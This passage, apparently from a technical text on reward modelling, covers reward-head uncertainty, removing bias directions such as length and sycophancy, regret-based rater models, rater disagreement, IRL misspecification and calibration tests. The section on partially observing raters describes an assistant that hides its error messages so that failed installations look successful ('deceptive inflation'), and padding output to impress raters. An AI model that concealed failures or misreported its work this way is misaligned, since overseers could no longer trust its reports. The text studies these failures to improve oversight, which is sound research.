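A developer with 30 comparisons would still have some doubt about the long answer. With 30,000, the posterior would contain hardly any uncertainty, so penalising uncertain rewards wouldn't help.

A developer can sometimes detect a false model by fitting the head separately to different subsets of the data, because under a false model the best-fitting weights depend on which pairs the raters judged. Here, the first two kinds of pair alone give a length weight of 1.22, and the third kind alone gives 0.85. With 10,000 pairs of each kind, both estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so chance can't explain the gap. The check fails if the raters' mistake looks exactly like a preference. For example, if they always value length as though it were worth 1 point, the data fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly with the wrong reward.

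### Rewards that are not linear in the hidden state

A posterior over the head also assumes that the intended reward is linear in the frozen hidden state, which can fail when the value of one feature depends on another. For example, agreeing with the user is good when the user is right and bad when the user is wrong. If the hidden state records whether the response agrees and whether the user is right, but not the combination, a linear head can only give agreement the same weight on every prompt. Whether the user is right is a feature of the prompt, so its term cancels from the margin between two responses to that prompt.

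Suppose users are right in 70% of the prompts, and raters pick the agreeing response 88% of the time when the user is right and 12% of the time when the user is wrong. Overall they pick it 65% of the time, which gives agreement a weight of 0.63. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation of this weight is about 0.02. But the correct margin is about 2 when the user is right and about −2 when the user is wrong. The raters made no systematic mistake. The posterior is narrow but wrong because no weight vector in the model can produce both margins.

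Changing w can correct some biases in real reward models but not others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, four recent ones and an older one built on DeBERTa. For each bias, they collected the final hidden states of responses with and without some property, such as extra length, and took the difference between the two averages. They scaled this difference to a unit vector p, then removed each hidden state's component along p before computing the reward.

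For a linear head, this is equivalent to replacing w with w − (w·p)p. In the example with skimming raters, removing the length direction turns (1.24, 1.05) into (1.24, 0), which ranks every pair as the intended reward does. Justifying this change requires a judgement that length shouldn't matter, which the comparisons alone can't supply. A prior that fixes one weight at zero relies on a similar judgement.

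To test whether a property lies along a single direction, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect it in the hidden state, removed the direction the classifier used, and trained a second classifier. The table gives the range of each classifier's AUC across the five models. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

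| Property | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the chosen answer in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Resemblance to a particular model's style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with a wrong user rather than a right one | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Length and uncertainty are easy to detect, and removing one direction eliminates most of the signal. In the smallest of the recent models, though, a second classifier could still detect length with an AUC of 0.77. The classifiers often couldn't distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one even before this removal, as in the example above.

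The paper also classes style as a complex bias, but this test supports that less clearly because the figures for style resemble those for position. The main evidence on style is that rewards correlate with how much more probable a text is under one language model than under others. These correlations average only about 0.1 in absolute value, although all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37.

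Removing a direction worked well for the simpler biases. AllenAI's reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was verbose. Several recent models also penalise length, probably because their developers tried to remove the older bias towards long answers. Removing the length direction from AllenAI's model raised its accuracy to 76% when the correct answer was verbose and left it almost unchanged when the correct answer was concise. Across the five models, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points, and removing the uncertainty direction nearly eliminated this drop.

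When applied to agreement with users, the same edit reduced good behaviour as well as bad. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with users who were wrong 16.0% of the time after the edit, down from 36.5%. But it also sided less often with users who were right on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, with the rate falling from 57.0% to 16.8%.

More varied comparisons can therefore correct the weight on length, but a linear head on frozen features still can't learn to distinguish appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. That requires a nonlinear head or different features, such as those of a network already trained as a reward model. *RewardUQ* found that using such features matters more than the choice of uncertainty method.

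### Choices that follow regret

When raters compare parts of a trajectory, the usual model assumes that they add up the rewards they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They propose replacing the summed reward with regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

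V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the most total reward an agent can still collect from a given state.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal 5 steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first segment ends 3 steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends 7 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of raters prefer the first.

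Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret always determine which policies are optimal, even if raters make no mistakes and the discount is unknown, while choices based on summed reward don't always do so. For example, adding 2 points to every step changes no choice between segments of equal length, but turns a penalty of 1 point per step into a bonus, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. They also collected choices about a gridworld delivery task from people recruited online. The regret model predicted these choices better than the summed-reward model, and the rewards inferred with it led to better policies.

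The difference matters less for ordinary preference data. Knox and colleagues note that the two models are identical when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and have predictable transitions. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions if the task ends with the response.

When raters compare single turns in a longer conversation, their preferences can reflect what they expect to happen later. Suppose a direct answer is worth 1, while a clarifying question is worth nothing in itself but leads to an answer worth 3. A rater who thinks ahead prefers the question by a margin of 2. If the developer treats this margin as the difference in reward between the two turns and sets the direct answer at 1, the question gets 3. A policy trained on the sum over turns can then keep raising its total by asking more questions.

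The regret model of raters also has a weakness, because it assumes that they can recognise the best decision. This is plausible in a small gridworld but less so for a medical answer or a large software project.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who judges a coding assistant may read its final message and a short log but none of the commands it ran. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that such a rater forms a belief about what happened from what she sees, then chooses according to expected reward under that belief. They prove that if each outcome always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy that looks best to the rater.

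One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 5 and a failed one 0. A rater who sees a log without errors thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so she values the result at 4. A failed installation therefore gets a learned reward of 4 if the assistant hides the error and 0 if the error is visible. More comparisons only make the posterior more certain of this 4-point difference between two equally bad outcomes.

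Lang and colleagues show that when this kind of training leads to a worse policy than the true reward would, the policy makes its results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), spends effort on making a good impression (overjustification), or both. An assistant that fills its output with unnecessary detail to prove that everything went well would be overjustifying.

The natural remedy is to model the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each outcome by a vector of features and assume that the rater responds to the features she believes are present. If she sees a robot hand in front of a ball, thinks it has grasped the ball and approves, her approval is evidence that grasping is good. For a reward head, this would mean fitting w to the features the rater believes are present, then applying it to the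 actual ones.

Knowing the rater's beliefs may not be enough. In the installation example, let a be the value of a working installation and b the value of a hidden failure, both measured relative to a visible failure. The rater's view of the clean log gives

0.8a + 0.2b = 4.

The solution a = 5, b = 0 is correct, but a = 4, b = 4 and a = 3, b = 8 also fit. Suppose that after seeing a second kind of log, she thinks the installation is equally likely to have worked or failed, and she values that log at 2.5. Then 0.5a + 0.5b = 2.5, and only a = 5, b = 0 satisfies both equations. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the value of every outcome if the rater's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

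A rough model of the rater's beliefs can still be useful. If the developer wrongly assumes that a clean log makes her 95% confident, the two equations give a = 4.2 and b = 0.8. The hidden failure still gets too much reward, but far less than the 4 points it gets when the developer ignores her beliefs.

The obstacle is finding out what raters believe, especially when the work they are rating is too complex for them to follow. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a large pretrained model to build a model of raters' beliefs that is flexible enough to include the true one. Their paper is purely theoretical, so nobody has yet shown that this works with real raters.

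### Raters who disagree with each other

Even careful, fully informed raters can want different things. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question where 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's choice gives 49% of people the response they like less. A single reward fitted to everyone's choices scores the two responses only 0.04 apart.

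Their solution is to learn shared features and give each person a separate weight vector, in effect a personal reward head. For someone new, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using a few of that person's comparisons. They report that the benefit grows with the number of raters and with how much the raters' preferences differ.

Their analysis also shows why the number of comparisons can be misleading. Suppose m raters judge n pairs each. Apart from a smaller term, their bound on the gap between a reward model's average loss on the training data and its average loss across the population is proportional to

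√[(A/n + B)/m].

Here A measures how much the loss varies among one rater's comparisons, and B measures how much the average loss varies between raters. Collecting more pairs per rater reduces only the first part.

For illustration, let A = 0.2 and B = 0.05.

| Raters | Pairs per rater | √[(A/n + B)/m] |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.072 |
| 10 | unlimited | 0.071 |
| 40 | unlimited | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 |

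A thousand people who each judge one pair provide better evidence about the population than 40 people who judge any number of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors. The posterior for a single head counts every comparison as separate evidence about one set of weights, so it keeps narrowing as the same contractors label more pairs. It may describe those contractors accurately and still be far too narrow to describe the wider population.

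Separate heads can represent disagreement, but someone must still decide how much weight each person's preferences get when one response has to serve everyone.

### How small an error can matter

Models of human choice may all be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead only to small errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate studied this for IRL with unlimited data. In the three standard models they considered, the demonstrator behaves optimally, follows the noisy choice rule of Bayesian IRL, or maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

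They first asked which errors still lead to a reward that ranks all policies correctly. With the two noisy models, a wrong noise level does, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. No other error does, and with the optimal model, no error does. The mistakes of the skimming raters above always favour longer responses, so a different noise level alone can't account for them.

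A reward that ranks policies almost correctly might be good enough, so Skalse and Abate also measured the size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. They proved that the error can be at least 0.5 if either the assumed discount or the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong.

Potential shaping explains the result for the discount. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't affect behaviour under the discount γ, so demonstrations can't rule it out, however large Φ is. Suppose the true discount is 0.99 and the assumed one is 0.98. A shaping term that cancels under 0.98 leaves −0.01 × Φ(s′) at each step under 0.99. If Φ is −1,000 in some state, the agent gets an unintended bonus of 10 points whenever it enters that state.

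They also proved that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. Suppose one demonstrator values A over B by 0.001 and another values B over A by 0.001. Under the noisy choice rule, they choose A 50.02% and 49.98% of the time, so they behave almost identically even though their rewards are opposite. They acknowledge that this proof depends on rewards very close to zero, and people rarely collect demonstrations from someone who is nearly indifferent to the outcome.

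These are worst-case results, and a prior that makes very large values of Φ unlikely would reduce the danger. They also apply only partly to preference data for language models. When raters compare complete responses, the discount between tokens doesn't enter the likelihood and the transitions are known exactly. The results are more relevant to methods that infer a reward for each token, and to agents that use tools whose outputs are hard to predict. They do show that a mostly accurate model of behaviour doesn't guarantee a mostly accurate reward.

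### Policy training produces new kinds of response

Even with perfect raters and good features, the posterior is reliable only for responses similar to those in the preference dataset, and policy training changes which responses matter.

Suppose a harmless but worthless phrase appears in one of every 10,000 responses from the reference model. A dataset of 60,000 pairs then contains about 12 pairs in which one response has the phrase. Even if raters don't care about the phrase, there is a 7% chance that they prefer the response with it in at least 9 of the 12 pairs. With thousands of such phrases and quirks in the data, this will happen to many of them.

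The table shows the results if the response with the phrase wins exactly 9 of the 12 pairs and the other features balance out. The last column comes from the exact solution for the optimal policy with β = 0.1.

| Prior standard deviation | Fitted weight | Posterior standard deviation | Responses with the phrase after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.013% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 19% |
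| 10 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 85% |

The data are the same in every row, but the phrase stays rare under some priors and appears in most responses under others. The posterior standard deviation also changes with the prior, so a penalty for uncertainty does too. Held-out comparisons help little in choosing between these priors, because only one pair in 5,000 contains the phrase. If no pair contained it, the posterior for its weight would be the same as the prior.

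Developers can label new comparisons of the tuned policy's responses, as Asghari and colleagues do continually. Raters would then see the phrase often, and its weight would soon fall to about zero. But further training can make another rare feature common, so labelling has to continue as long as the policy keeps changing. New comparisons also change the mix of pairs, which changes the best-fitting weights if the model of the rater is wrong. Combining old and new data then gives a compromise between two wrong sets of weights.

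### Checking calibration without a known reward

In a gridworld, researchers can test the whole procedure by drawing a true reward from the prior, simulating a rater's choices, computing the posterior and checking whether its 90% intervals contain the true weights. Over many repetitions, the intervals should contain them about 90% of the time. Researchers can also replace the simulated rater with real people. Knox and colleagues did this in their delivery task, where they knew the true reward and could calculate how well each learned policy performed. Researchers can similarly use Atari scores to measure a learned policy's performance.

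No one has a list of correct rewards for essays or medical advice, so developers usually hold back some of the human comparisons and test whether the reward model predicts them. This test can detect overconfident choice probabilities, but it can't show whether the choices reflect what people want. In the example with skimming raters, the false weights predict 72% of new choices correctly, the most any model could achieve from these features. The intended weights predict only 65%, so a developer who selected the reward model with the best held-out accuracy would choose the false weights.

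Standard benchmarks can be just as insensitive. When Fein and colleagues removed the length, position and uncertainty directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of response rankings, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, even though the same kinds of edit had greatly changed how the models treated verbose and hesitant answers. Removing the biases therefore did little harm, but it was also almost impossible to detect them from the benchmark score.

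Targeted tests are more informative. Fein and colleagues held the correctness of an answer fixed and varied only its length or tone, mostly on questions with known answers. Such tests come closest to having a known reward, but researchers have to suspect a particular bias before they can test for it, and the tests are hard to build for open-ended writing.

The other common substitute is a larger "gold" reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It can score any response, including those a tuned policy generates, so it can reveal overoptimisation that a fixed set of human comparisons would miss. Researchers can also check whether the gold margins fall within the posterior's intervals as often as they should.

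But a gold model leaves out most of the problems in this section. When researchers draw labels from it using the Bradley-Terry model, the assumed model of the rater is correct by design. The simulated raters never skim, have all the information the gold model has, and share one reward. Coste and colleagues reversed some of the labels, which imitates random mistakes but not a consistent bias towards length.

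The gold model may also share errors with the smaller models, as members of an ensemble with the same pretraining do with each other. If both give higher scores to one language model's style, a policy that adopts this style will appear to improve under both. A gold model trained on ordinary responses may also be unreliable on the strange ones that heavy optimisation produces.

A more demanding test would keep the gold model but make the simulated raters worse in realistic ways. Some could skim, some could see only the final message, and different groups could follow different gold models. Researchers could then check how often the posterior's intervals contain the right margins and how quickly that rate falls as the raters get worse. The test would still depend on guesses about how real people make mistakes, but it would measure how much those guesses affect the results.
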